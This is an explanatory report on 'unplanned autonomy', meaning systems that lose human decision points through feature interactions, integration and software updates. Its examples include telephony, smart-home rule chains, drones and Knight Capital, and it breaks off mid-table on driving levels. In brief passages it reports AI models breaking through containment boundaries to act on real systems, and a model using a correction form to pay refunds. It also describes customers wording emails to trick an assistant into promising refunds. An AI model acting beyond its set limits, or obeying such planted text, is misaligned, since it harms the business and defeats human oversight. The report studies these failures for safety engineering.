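# Unplanned autonomy: how integration, software updates and feature interaction make systems act on their own

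## What unplanned autonomy is

A system has unplanned autonomy when it takes consequential actions without a person's decision, although its designers neither intended it to be autonomous nor assessed it as such. Safety engineers began to write about this, under the name "accidental autonomy", after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019. It can also happen in an office. Suppose a company buys an email assistant that drafts replies, and an employee reads each draft before sending it. Some months later the supplier adds a setting that sends all waiting drafts at nine every morning, and the employee, who has found the drafts good, switches it on. The assistant still only drafts replies, and the scheduler sends them at a set hour, as schedulers have done for decades. Nobody built either component to carry on a correspondence, but together they now do, exchanging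 messages with customers that no employee has read.

### Autonomy belongs to an action

Whether the assistant is autonomous depends on the action, so it makes little sense to ask the question of the assistant as a whole. It always drafted autonomously, since it produced text whenever a message came in. It depended on the employee to send messages until the new setting arrived, and it still cannot delete mail or pay out a refund.

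Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also treats autonomy as emerging in deployment from the model's behaviour, the user's supervision and the product's design. By default, users of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, must approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switch to full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share is above 40%. This shows that users determine a good part of a system's autonomy after the engineers have finished, although Claude Code is not a case of unplanned autonomy because it was planned as an agent.

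The schedule changed the assistant's authority, meaning what a system is able and permitted to do without asking, including how far and how often. A cap of ten messages a day would give it less authority than no cap. The schedule also closed a control loop, which is the cycle of sensing, deciding, acting and sensing the result. That loop no longer runs through the employee. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, describe the cycle as sense, understand, decide and act, and point out that a system's actions change the surroundings it senses next. A customer's answer to an automatic reply is one such change.

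### The last function a person performs

The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis gives a more detailed account of what a person contributes. In *Autonomous Systems* (2018), he defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to achieve a set of coordinated goals by its own means, without human intervention, while adapting to changes in its environment. He divides this capacity into five functions, which correspond to the email example as it was before the schedule.

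| Function | What it covers | Who performed it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Interpreting stimuli and picking out the relevant information | The assistant, reading incoming mail |
| Reflection | Building and updating a model of the environment | The assistant, tracking what each customer has asked for |
| Goal management | Choosing which goals suit the situation | The employee, deciding whether a reply should go out at all |
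| Planning | Working out how to reach the chosen goals | The assistant, composing the draft |
| Self-adaptation | Adjusting behaviour, goals and plans through learning and reasoning | The assistant, learning from the employee's edits |

According to Sifakis, a system becomes more autonomous in one of five functions when a machine takes over that function from a person, and it is fully autonomous when machines perform all five. He also observes that automated components are often part of processes in which people supply the autonomy. In a factory, for example, programmable controllers run the machines while qualified staff supervise and coordinate.

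The steps are therefore unequal. A system with its third or fourth function automated still stops without a person, but automating the last function lets it continue, and that may take only trivial engineering (in the email example, a timer). The timer doesn't manage goals in any serious sense. It replaces the employee's judgement with automatic approval, so the assistant acts alone without having become any better at deciding when to act. Self-adaptation also suffers, because the employee no longer reads and corrects the drafts.

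Sifakis distinguishes autonomous systems from merely automated ones, though both act by themselves. His example of an automated system is a thermostat, which follows an explicit rule for a fixed set of goals, in an environment it can fully observe and with stimuli that need no interpretation. The distinction is reasonable for judging how hard a system is to build. It is less useful for finding missing human decisions, because a simple rule can do great harm when nobody reviews its output before it takes effect. The 737 MAX flight-control function is probably automated in Sifakis's sense.

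### A test for missing decisions

No standard or paper supplies a yes-or-no test for this kind of change, so this report uses its own working test, which is whether any path leads from a trigger to an action without passing a human decision point. A trigger is whatever starts the processing, such as a message, a clock time or a sensor reading. A human decision point is a step where an action cannot go ahead unless a person chooses to let it.

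That wording rules out several things that look like supervision. A notice that a message will be sent in ten minutes unless someone cancels it is not a decision point, because the message is sent even if the employee is at lunch. Nor is a standing permission, which is a single approval covering later actions the person will not see in advance. The employee who switched on the schedule did not decide to send Tuesday's reply to a customer who was threatening to sue. The word "any" also means that approval buttons on ten routes are not enough if an eleventh, such as a queue that resends failed messages, bypasses them.

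A system can still act on its own while someone monitors it. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025), a framework that rates AI systems from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions, separates independence from human intervention from independence from constant real-time monitoring. For example, an employee who watches the sent folder is monitoring the system, but can only apologise for a message after it has gone out.

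The path test identifies autonomy of any kind, planned or unplanned. Thermostats and fire alarms both have a path from trigger to action with no person on it, but their makers intended and tested them to work that way, so their autonomy is planned. Autonomy is unplanned only if the action also has consequences that matter and the designers neither intended nor assessed the system's taking it alone.

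Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, put a number on how far a robot can do without help. They call the set of all courses of events that its algorithm can produce within a time limit its behaviour potential, BP. The courses that pass through a goal state form its success potential, SP. The ratio of the two is the robot's fulfilment:

Fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|

A thermostat with a strong enough air conditioner scores 1 when its goal is to keep a room at or below a set temperature. It needs no human help to do this, even though it can do very few things.

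For the email assistant, the score depends heavily on the goal. If the goal is "a reply has gone out within a day", the score was zero before the schedule, because the assistant could not send a reply alone, and is close to 1 afterwards. If the goal is "a correct reply has gone out", the score drops by the share of bad drafts, which the employee used to catch. A supplier who measures only the rate of replies sent will miss these errors and conclude that the employee was unnecessary.

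### What designers intended and what the system does

Many definitions of autonomy refer to the designers' intentions. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of the familiar levels of driving automation, assigns roles to driver and vehicle according to the design of the system and "not necessarily to the actual performance" of either. In an example from the international edition, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a driver who stops monitoring the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. Observing a car on the road is therefore not enough to determine its level, and the *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* notes that correct classification requires the manufacturer's description of how people should use the feature.

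Similar wording appears outside the literature on cars. Porter and colleagues rate a system based on how its developers intend to deploy it. They also quote the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Under one of the older definitions that Goodrich and colleagues survey, autonomous agents realise the goals or tasks "for which they are designed".

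There are good reasons to define autonomy by the designers' intent. A manufacturer has to know its duties before it sells the first car, and a driver should not be able to escape responsibility by looking at a phone. For unplanned autonomy, though, this definition always gives the wrong answer. The designers did not intend an autonomous system and their documents describe a drafting aid, so the system counts as a drafting aid, whatever it does in use. The label can also do harm. Porter and colleagues warn that a low autonomy level can lead people to regard a system as low risk and to overlook other features that make it hard for an operator to keep the system safe.

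A functional definition of autonomy is based on behaviour, so it can apply to a system that would surprise its own designers. McDermid and colleagues begin by defining an autonomous system as one that can operate independently of human control. Porter and colleagues define autonomy as the capacity to accomplish objectives independently of human operational control, although they rate systems by intended deployment. Sifakis wants to tie the concept to functionality rather than to any particular technique, including machine learning. However, McDermid and colleagues then reintroduce intent by refining their definition with a clause about the objectives that autonomous systems "are intended to achieve". That is harmless in a paper for developers who know they are building an autonomous system, but this report concerns developers who do not know it.

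Defining unplanned autonomy only by what a system does would be too broad, because the definition would include every thermostat. After finding autonomy in a system, an engineer still needs the record of what the designers intended and assessed to tell whether anyone planned it.

The choice of definition has practical effects because much safety work starts with developers stating what a system does on its own. Engineers look for hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm under some conditions. In the email example, an unread message in the sending queue is a hazard, and harm follows if the message is wrong and the recipient acts on it. Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The process that McDermid and colleagues set out for autonomous systems has eight phases, and the first starts by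 defining the system's autonomous capabilities. The operating scenarios, hazards and safety requirements all build on that step. A team that believes it has made a drafting aid has no autonomous capabilities to define, so nobody looks for the hazards of sending. The company may then have a sound safety case for drafting that doesn't cover the automatic sending that began when the employee changed the setting.

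### Where the term comes from

The phrase "accidental autonomy" seems to have started as the title of a blog post, the University of York's *Accidental autonomy*, which John McDermid published on 8 November 2019. McDermid directed the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which researched the safety of robots and autonomous systems. The post describes the idea but uses the phrase only in its title. McDermid wrote that Boeing may never have conceived of the 737 MAX's flight-control function as an autonomous system, but that it was in effect one because it took decisions about stall without involving the pilots. If the function is autonomous, somebody has to ask how a person takes control back from it, and engineers who don't think of it as autonomous have little reason to do so. McDermid's answer is that pilots need both knowledge and time.

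Three months later, on 11 February 2020, Alastair Faulkner and Mark Nicholson presented a paper on the term at a safety engineering conference in York. The programme, SCSC's *Safety-Critical Systems Symposium 2020* (2020), lists their talk in the opening session, after a keynote on the 737 MAX accidents. Nicholson, like McDermid, worked at the University of York, so the paper is likely connected to the blog post, although its abstract does not mention a connection.

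In *The Emergence of Accidental Autonomy*, Faulkner and Nicholson (2020) focus more on combined effects than on any single misclassified function. According to the abstract, subtle, incremental changes in technology and pressure to cut costs accumulate until together they are safety-significant. They call the resulting system property "additionality". Reuse adds to the problem because approval of a system made from reused parts depends on how well the assessor knows those parts in their context of use.

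The same idea applies in an office. A reviewer could fairly call the schedule harmless, since people have always been able to delay messages they have written. A reviewer could also call the drafting component harmless, since a person reads every draft. Each reviewer was right at the time, but the drafting component removes the assumption that a person wrote the message, and the schedule removes the assumption that a person reads it.

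The abstract describes accidental autonomy as systems that implement safety-related functionality or services without human oversight. This is narrower than the definition at the start of this section. It excludes the email assistant, which endangers nobody's life, and might exclude a system that a person watches closely but cannot stop in time. The wider definition includes both, because money, legal commitments and private data can also be at stake when a system acts without a decision.

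### Malfunctions, intrusions and agents that exceed their instructions

Suppose a customer receives a message promising a refund the company does not owe. The schedule is one possible explanation, but there are others, and they call for different remedies.

In unplanned autonomy, every part can meet its specification. On the 737 MAX, for example, the flight-control software implemented its requirements as written. In a malfunction, a part fails to meet its specification, and repairing it restores the human decision point. A bug that made the send button register a click nobody made would have been a malfunction. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and argues for looking beyond the technical component to how a system interacts with people, other systems and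 its surroundings. More testing of the drafting component and the scheduler separately would not have revealed the refund message. But malfunctions become more dangerous once the path exists, because a misread date or a corrupted customer record can now result in a sent message.

Or an outsider might have stolen the employee's password and written the message. In that case a person still made the decision, but it was the wrong person, and the remedy is to lock the intruder out. This problem can overlap with unplanned autonomy. A customer could word an email to trick the assistant into promising a refund, which works far better when nobody reads the drafts. Blocking that customer would not stop others from doing the same.

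Unplanned autonomy is most easily confused with the failure of a planned agent, a system that is given a goal and uses tools to carry out steps it chooses. If the company had bought an agent to handle its correspondence and told it never to offer refunds, the message would have breached a limit that somebody had set. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) discusses three incidents of this type, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke through the boundaries meant to contain them and acted against real systems. These were not cases of unplanned autonomy, even though nobody had specifically authorised the actions, because the developers had built the models to act and had set boundaries for them. An investigator can ask why those boundaries failed, but the scheduled email assistant has no boundary to investigate because nobody thought that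 sending emails needed one.

Much of the argument about how autonomous AI should be also assumes that someone planned the agent. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks to people grow as users cede more control to an agent. That may well be right, but ceding control suggests that the user knows roughly what they are giving up. The employee who switched on the schedule thought it would save some clicking. A rule against developing fully autonomous agents would not have stopped the employee or the supplier, because neither was trying to develop one.

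## How separately built features combine

The email assistant began to act alone when an employee switched on a second feature alongside the first. A feature is a unit of function that engineers can build, add or switch on separately, and a feature interaction occurs when the presence of one feature changes how another behaves. Telephone engineers encountered such interactions decades earlier. According to Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999), a guide from the telephone company AT&T, computer-controlled switches made features possible in the 1960s, and the industry has thought of its software in terms of features ever since. By the early 1980s, it regarded feature interactions as an important problem (Zave, *About Feature Interaction*).

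Telephony is prone to feature interaction problems because every feature alters the same basic service, a live conversation. The way companies work adds to these problems. In *Feature interaction* (2002), a review of the field, Calder, Kolberg and colleagues observe that different developers usually add features at different times and test each one in isolation.

Not all interactions do harm. Au and Atlee (1997), in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, point out that features interact by definition, since each is added to change how the existing service behaves. Zave gives the example of a doctor who phones patients from home, using two features that together do what neither could do alone. One shows the patient the doctor's professional number instead of the home number, and if the patient calls back later, the other finds the doctor wherever he or she is.

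### Call waiting and call forwarding

Calder and colleagues introduce the subject with the classic bad interaction, which can occur when a single customer has two popular phone features. When a call comes in during a conversation, call waiting has to sound a tone so that the customer can switch to the new call. Call forwarding when busy has to send that same call to another number, such as a colleague's desk.

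1. A first call arrives. The line is free, so neither feature acts. The phone rings and the customer answers.
2. A second call arrives during the conversation, and the switch finds the line busy.
3. A busy line is the condition for both features. Call waiting instructs the switch to hold the call and sound the tone, while call forwarding instructs it to send the call to the colleague.
4. The switch can do only one of these things. If it forwards the call, the customer hears no tone. If it sounds the tone, the colleague's phone never rings.

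One feature therefore breaks its requirement whatever the switch does, although both passed their tests. If nobody has set an order, the outcome may depend on which piece of code happens to run first. Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, have a compact notation for this. Let F₁ and F₂ be the features and R₁ and R₂ their requirements, let ⊨ mean "satisfies", and let ⊕ mean running two features together. Then:

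F₁ ⊨ R₁ and F₂ ⊨ R₂, but F₁ ⊕ F₂ ⊭ R₁ ∧ R₂

The requirements for call forwarding and call waiting contradict each other whenever the line is busy, so debugging will not help. Somebody has to find out what the customer wants. In *Feature Interaction in Internet Telephony*, Lennox and Schulzrinne (2000) proposed that users state this directly by programming what to do when the phone is busy, instead of picking "call forward" and "call waiting" from a menu.

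Asking the user works when one person owns both features. Calder and colleagues also describe a case with two owners. Customer A has barred calls from A's own phone to customer C, and customer B forwards calls to C when busy. If A rings B while B is talking, either A's phone reaches C despite the bar or B's forwarding fails, and no single user can decide which.

### Three forms of interaction

Features can conflict when they share an actuator, which is whatever carries out a command, such as a motor, a lock or the part of a switch that routes calls. For example, call waiting and call forwarding both control how the same call is routed. Au and Atlee describe a similar conflict over hardware, in which call waiting and three-way calling each need a bridge (the component that supports a second call), but the switch allots only one to each line.

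One feature can change a condition that another feature relies on. Automatic callback lets a caller who gets a busy signal ask the switch to ring back once the line is free. If the person being called has call waiting, the caller gets no busy signal and so cannot activate callback, even though that person is already on another call. The two features never issue competing commands, and they belong to different customers, who may never learn why callback doesn't work.

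Features can form a chain, in which the output of one sets off another. In one of Zave's examples, a customer blocks an unwelcome caller. The blocking feature plays the caller a ringing sound without ringing any phone. Voice mail then handles the call as unanswered and prompts the caller to leave a message, which the customer finds later. A chain can also form a loop. If an office worker forwards her desk phone to a service that forwards calls to wherever she is, a call made while she is at her desk passes back and forth between the phone and the service.

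*Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues, 2017) defines a link in such a chain for simple rules, each with one trigger and one action. Rule A links to rule B if A's action is B's trigger, or if A's action changes a physical condition that B's trigger monitors, such as temperature or light. Two linked rules amount to a third rule that nobody wrote, which runs from A's trigger to B's action.

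### When an interaction removes a decision

Separately built features can combine into a rule that nobody wrote, and that rule can remove a decision a person used to make. *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (Ozmen, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes two smart-home apps, one that turns on the lights when it detects smoke and another that locks the door when the lights come on. Suppose the household used to turn on the lights by hand. The door then locked only when somebody indoors, who could see what was going on, pressed a switch. Once the smoke app can also turn on the lights, a fire can lock the door without anyone choosing to lock it.

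Zave describes an older example from email. Bob corresponds with Alice through a remailer, a service that hides his address behind an anonymous one, and then sets up an automatic reply when he goes on holiday. When Alice writes to the anonymous address, the remailer forwards her message to Bob's real mailbox, and the automatic reply goes back to her from his real address. Bob chose to stay anonymous and to tell people he was away, but the two features together reveal his identity to Alice without his choosing it.

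A feature interaction amounts to unplanned autonomy when it lets a consequential action bypass every human decision point and nobody intended or assessed the bypass. If the combination does the wrong thing without taking a decision away from anyone, it is a fault. The call waiting conflict, the lost callback and the endless forwarding are all faults. They frustrate customers, but no switch takes a consequential action that a person would previously have had to approve. The blocked caller's message arrives without anybody's approval, but the customer can delete it, so it hardly counts as consequential.

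Chains of features are the most obvious way to lose a human decision point, but a changed condition can have the same effect. Suppose a purchasing system asks a manager to approve any order above $500, and a new feature splits large orders by delivery date. An order for $2,000 may now go out as five orders for $400, none of which requires approval, even though the approval step still works.

A system's autonomy can be partly planned and partly unplanned. Suppose a homeowner writes a rule to open the window when the room gets hot, without the homeowner's approval each time. If a heater can also trigger the rule, the window will open on winter nights as well as summer afternoons. The homeowner never considered the winter openings, so they are best counted as unplanned autonomy if they matter, for instance because a burglar could get into the empty house.

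### The number of combinations

With n features, the number of possible pairs is n(n − 1)/2 and the number of possible triples is n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6. For a system with 30 features:

Pairs: 30 × 29 / 2 = 435

Triples: 30 × 29 × 28 / 6 = 4,060

An engineer who spent ten minutes on each combination of 30 features would need about 73 hours for the pairs and 677 hours for the triples. Adding one more feature creates 30 new pairs and 435 new triples, so a team that adds a small feature late in a project has much more to check than the feature itself. With groups of every size included, 30 features give more than a billion combinations. Calder and colleagues conclude that neither manual inspection nor simple testing is tractable. This is one reason researchers turned to automated methods such as model checking, which *IotSan* (2018) applies to smart-home apps.

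These figures count possible interactions and are a poor guide to how many occur, since most pairs of features are probably unrelated. *Exploring Feature Interactions in the Wild*, a position paper, says researchers know too little about the kinds of interaction found in real systems.

Chains are also easier to search for than the number of triples suggests. A chain of three rules is two linked pairs, so a program can find all the linked pairs and build longer chains from them. Judging whether a chain is dangerous is harder, because each link may be harmless on its own. For example, it is sensible to turn on lights in a fire and to lock the door in the evening.

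### Studies of household rules

IFTTT, short for "if this, then that", lets ordinary people connect devices and online accounts through rules that its users called recipes, such as "if my fitness tracker logs 10,000 steps, post to Twitter". Surbatovich and colleagues analysed 19,323 unique recipes, taken from all those that users had shared publicly by May 2016. They labelled each trigger and action by who could cause it and who could learn of it. By these labels, 49.9% of the recipes could expose private information or give outsiders some control over the user's devices or data.

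This percentage concerns single recipes, so it does not measure hidden interactions. To count chains, the researchers needed to know which recipes each person used together, but they didn't have that data. They estimated from press reports that IFTTT ran about 20 recipes per user per day, then simulated users by drawing sets of 20, 30 or 40 recipes, 500 times for each method of selection.

| Recipes in the set | How the researchers chose them | Average number of chains | Average number of chains with a potentially unsafe recipe |
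|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 most popular, 10 at random | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 30 | At random, weighted by popularity | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 20 most popular, 10 at random | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 30 most popular, 10 at random | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Nearly all the chains had just two recipes. A simulated user with 30 recipes had one or two chains among 435 possible pairs, or less than half a percent. The user could not easily tell which pairs formed chains, because IFTTT did not show how one recipe might set off another. In one chain from the study, when somebody tags the user in a Facebook photo, a recipe saves the photo to an album on the user's phone, and another recipe publishes every new photo in that album on the photo-sharing site Flickr. Any Facebook contact who can tag the user can therefore publish a picture on the user's public page.

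The method probably finds too many chains, because the researchers could not see where people had put their sensors or what temperatures they had chosen, and they assumed that any smart power switch might control a heater or a fan. In *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020) later examined 732 rules that 28 users had installed. They found that significantly fewer rules posed realistic risks than the earlier work had suggested, although they also found new kinds of privacy risk. The follow-up is small, and it is more relevant to the 49.9% figure than to the number of chains.

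#### Chains through the physical world

Ding and Hu (2018), in *On the Safety of IoT Device Physical Interaction Control*, looked for chains among apps for SmartThings, Samsung's smart-home platform. Their tool, IoTMon, finds each app's triggers and actions in its code, and uses words in the app's description, such as "humidity" or "bulb", to work out what the app senses or changes in the room. It then links any two apps that share a channel. The channel may be physical, such as temperature, smoke or motion, or part of the platform, such as the clock or the setting for whether anyone is home.

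The tool could analyse 135 of 185 official apps, and it found 162 unique chains among those 135. It marked 48 chains as risky, and the researchers agreed with 37 of these after examining all 48 by hand. The tool's risk score measures how far a chain departs from what single official apps do, so it detects unusual chains, and the manual check identified which of them were dangerous. No household is likely to install all 135 apps, so the total of 162 is not comparable with the one or two chains per simulated IFTTT user.

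Ding and Hu then built one of the chains with real devices. One app controlled a heater, and another opened the window of an imagined baby's room when the temperature rose too high. After the heater had run for about 35 minutes, the window opened. Only warm air connected the two apps, so an engineer who inspected the code of either app, or all the traffic on the home network, would have found no link.

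In a second test, a toaster that ran for 16 minutes produced enough smoke to set off a fire alarm app, which unlocked the front door. The scenario included a malicious app that had no access to the lock but could start the toaster by changing the home's mode, and so could indirectly unlock the door.

*Self-improving System Integration* (2021) treats cases like these as a form of integration, which means connecting systems so that the output of one can drive another. Bellman, Botev and colleagues distinguish deliberate connections from accidental ones that arise through a shared environment. They warn that a connection through the physical world can bypass the interfaces engineers designed. A shared environment can also be non-physical, such as a market where trading programs can affect one another through prices.

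Many of the physical chains that a tool infers from code may never occur in a particular home, because the heater is too weak or the sensor is in another room. *IoTSafe*, which combines code analysis with tests on running devices, identified 39 real physical interactions among 130 potential ones. The ratio may not hold for other homes or tools, but it is a good reason to treat a count such as 162 as the number of possible chains, not confirmed ones.

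To fix the problem with the heater and the window, Ding and Hu suggest having the window open only if a presence sensor detects somebody at home. This would make a burglary less likely, but the window would still open without a person deciding to open it, and even a baby's presence would meet the condition.

### Resolving conflicts while the system runs

Since engineers cannot check every combination in advance, some systems settle conflicts as they arise. The simplest method is a fixed priority. Zave describes a telephone system in which each method of handling a busy line has a condition, an action and a rank, and the switch carries out only the highest-ranked action whose condition holds. Engineers can add a new method without rewriting the old ones. Companies still use fixed orders. Alianza's *Feature cheat sheet*, which documents software for mobile networks, requires call diversion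 to run after call waiting, because call waiting may return a "busy" or "no answer" response. This order resolves the classic conflict between the two features, since diversion can handle a call that call waiting has failed to connect.

A fixed order fails when the right choice depends on circumstances. In another of Zave's examples, Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and has moved to Carol's desk for the day, Alice's calls should follow him. But if Bob is on holiday and Alice is borrowing his office, her calls should ring in that office, because Carol is Bob's secretary, not Alice's. No ranking of the forwarding features gives the right result in both cases.

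Giving one feature priority can also do too much harm by overriding the other. Chu and colleagues imagine a drone that is carrying an organ to a hospital when turbulence drains its battery. The delivery feature steers for the hospital, while the safe-landing feature steers for the nearest land. Always ranking landing first keeps the drone safe but may leave the patient without the organ, while ranking delivery first means the drone may crash with the organ on board.

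A more flexible method resolves each variable separately. Engineers decide in advance which value of a variable is safest, and when two features command different values, the system takes the safer one. If one feature in a car sets a speed of 60 and another sets 50, the car drives at 50. This works for speed, but many variables have no value that is always safest. A locked door, for example, is safer against burglars but more dangerous in a fire. The method also discards one of the two commands, which Chu and colleagues consider its main defect. In their example, one feature of a car steers around an obstacle while another keeps the car in its lane, and ignoring either could be dangerous.

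#### Weakening the requirements

Chu and colleagues propose to keep both features running and temporarily lower what one or both must achieve. They write requirements in a logic that scores how well a system meets them. Take the requirement that a drone stay above 5 metres for two seconds. Its score, called robustness, is the smallest margin during that time:

ρ = min (altitude − 5)

If the drone must stay at or above 5 metres and its altitude is 6, then 3, then 5.5 metres, the margins are 1, −2 and 0.5. The robustness is the smallest margin, −2, and the minus sign indicates a violation. Suppose the operator can tolerate an altitude as low as 2 metres. Against that threshold, the same flight has a robustness of 1, so lowering the threshold weakens the requirement by 1 − (−2) = 3. When two features conflict, a solver uses a model of the drone and its surroundings to predict the results of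 different actions. It searches for the sequence of actions that satisfies weakened versions of both requirements, within the operator's limits, with the smallest total weakening, Δ₁ + Δ₂.

The researchers tested this in a simulator with PX4, an open-source autopilot. The organ drone had to begin landing when its battery fell below 40%. The solver could lower that threshold to 20%, but it couldn't change the delivery deadline. A surveillance drone had to keep its distance from a pursuing drone and the edge of the map, and the solver could reduce either of the required distances. For each drone, the researchers generated 25 random scenarios and ran each one four times, twice with weakening and twice with a fixed priority that favoured a different feature each time.

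In both studies, weakening satisfied the two requirements better on average than priority did. Priority did better for whichever feature it favoured but far worse for the other. With the organ drone, even weakening had a negative average score, because a drone cannot land and fly on at the same time. The landing requirement still never fell below its 20% minimum. The solver took about 0.28 seconds on average, within the autopilot's half-second control cycle.

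The researchers had also predicted that weakening would give a stronger guarantee of the minimum requirements, but the results did not support this. The pursuer sometimes drove the surveillance drone into a position from which it could not avoid the boundary. No solution then existed for the solver to find, so the system executed one of the conflicting commands. The worst robustness for the boundary requirement was −22.26 with weakening, against −46.26 with priority, so weakening made the worst violation smaller but did not prevent it. Chu and colleagues recommend priority for critical functions such as emergency braking, where even a slight weakening is unacceptable. Their method depends on an accurate model of the surroundings, and they tested it only on pairs of features.

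A drone that keeps flying at 25% battery is trading safety for delivery without human approval. This is closer to a standing permission and is not unplanned autonomy, because an engineer foresaw the trade-off and set its limits. Whoever grants that permission should understand that a 40% battery limit may in practice be 20%.

None of these methods helps much against chains. The detector that Chu and colleagues use reports a conflict when two features change the same part of the environment. The smoke app changes the lights and the other app changes the lock, so the detector would report no conflict and the door would lock. All three methods also end with the system carrying out some command. A drone with half a second to act has little alternative, but a system about to publish a photo or send an email can usually wait for a person to approve it.

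## How software updates extend a system's authority

A software update can extend a system's authority without adding a feature that customers can see and switch on, such as call forwarding. It can do this by changing how far, how often or under what conditions an existing feature acts. The supplier may call the update an improvement, perhaps rightly, but nobody treats it as a decision about autonomy.

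### Six kinds of change

Suppose the company with the email assistant also lets it pay refunds of up to $20 for damaged goods, while an employee approves all other refunds and reads every reply. Any of these updates could take a decision away from that employee.

| Change | Example | What happens to the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wider range of command | The refund limit rises from $20 to $200 | Refunds that the employee used to approve go out alone |
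| Looser trigger condition | The refund rule covers late goods as well as damaged ones | More messages lead to a payment without approval |
| Removed prompt | The "Send this reply?" box no longer appears for regular customers | One route to sending loses its human decision point |
| Reactivated old code | A forgotten holiday routine starts answering mail again | A route that the company believed closed reopens |
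| Changed default | Automatic sending is on unless the employee turns it off | The employee must act to keep the decision |
| More capable model behind an unchanged interface | A new model works out that the form for correcting orders can also pay refunds | The permissions stay the same, but the assistant can do more with them |

Raising the limit and loosening the trigger mean that fewer refunds reach the approval step, but the step itself works as before, so a test of it will pass. A changed default is harder to object to because every user can still choose to approve each message, but an employee who never opens the settings page will not know about this choice.

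The new model is probably the hardest change to notice, because a reviewer who compares the permissions before and after the update will find no difference. The form for correcting orders could always pay refunds, but the old model never used it that way.

A supplier can also extend a system's authority openly. The carmaker Tesla publishes evidence for the exemptions it wants from European vehicle rules, and the first exemption in its *Article 39* is for "SIMs and HOR withholding on highways". In the UN rules on driver assistance, a SIM is a system-initiated manoeuvre, which the car begins without an instruction from the driver, and an HOR is a hands-on request, which reminds the driver to hold the wheel. Tesla was therefore asking to let its cars start manoeuvres on their own and withhold the reminder on highways. European rules did not otherwise allow the change, so Tesla had to supply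 evidence that somebody outside the company could examine.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Reactivated code, one of the changes in the table, cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders, such as a customer's order to buy 1,000 shares, and split them into smaller "child" orders that it sent to exchanges. By design, no person approved the child orders.

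1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was complete.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the software. This disabled it for Power Peg, but Knight did not retest the unused function.
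3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. Knight intended to delete Power Peg, so that setting the flag to "yes" would start only the new function.
4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. Knight had no written procedure that required a second technician to check, and nobody noticed.
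5. On 1 August, seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the same flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders no matter how many shares it had already traded.

In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades, or roughly 19,000 per order. The trades covered 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the market's volume and the price moved by over 10%, so other investors also traded at the wrong prices.

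Knight had warnings from 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system began sending staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". A separate batch of pre-market orders had triggered them. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. But the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

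The attempted repair made things worse. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Going back to the previous version is a standard response to a bad update, but it restored only the old software, and incoming orders still used the flag in its new sense. Power Peg was still on those seven servers, so the orders started it there too.

Knight's trading was automated by design, and only the revived function, Power Peg, was unplanned. Customers had placed the 212 orders and Knight wanted software to fill them, but nobody had authorised trades beyond the number of shares ordered, and nobody in 2012 had decided that Power Peg should trade at all. The missed server and the displaced counter were ordinary errors. The case involves unplanned autonomy because Power Peg could still send orders to the market from live servers during the nine years when Knight considered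 it retired. A search for paths from a trigger to an action therefore has to include unused code that the system can still call.

According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses, and retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have exposed the missing counter. Comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it would have caught the problem, whatever its cause. In its compliance review, Knight had mostly confirmed that existing controls worked and had not considered what SMARS might do if it malfunctioned. Ten months before the failure, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks accidentally traded on test data, and it had responded with fixes for that particular error. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule on brokers' access to markets.

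### Driver assistance and the SAE levels

Knight Capital was updating its own servers, whereas carmakers now send new driving software to cars owned by other people, who learned to drive them with an earlier version. In much of the law, the levels defined in SAE (2021) determine whether an update has turned driver assistance into autonomous driving.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
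|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or intervenes briefly, as in emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, responds to what the system misses and supervises |
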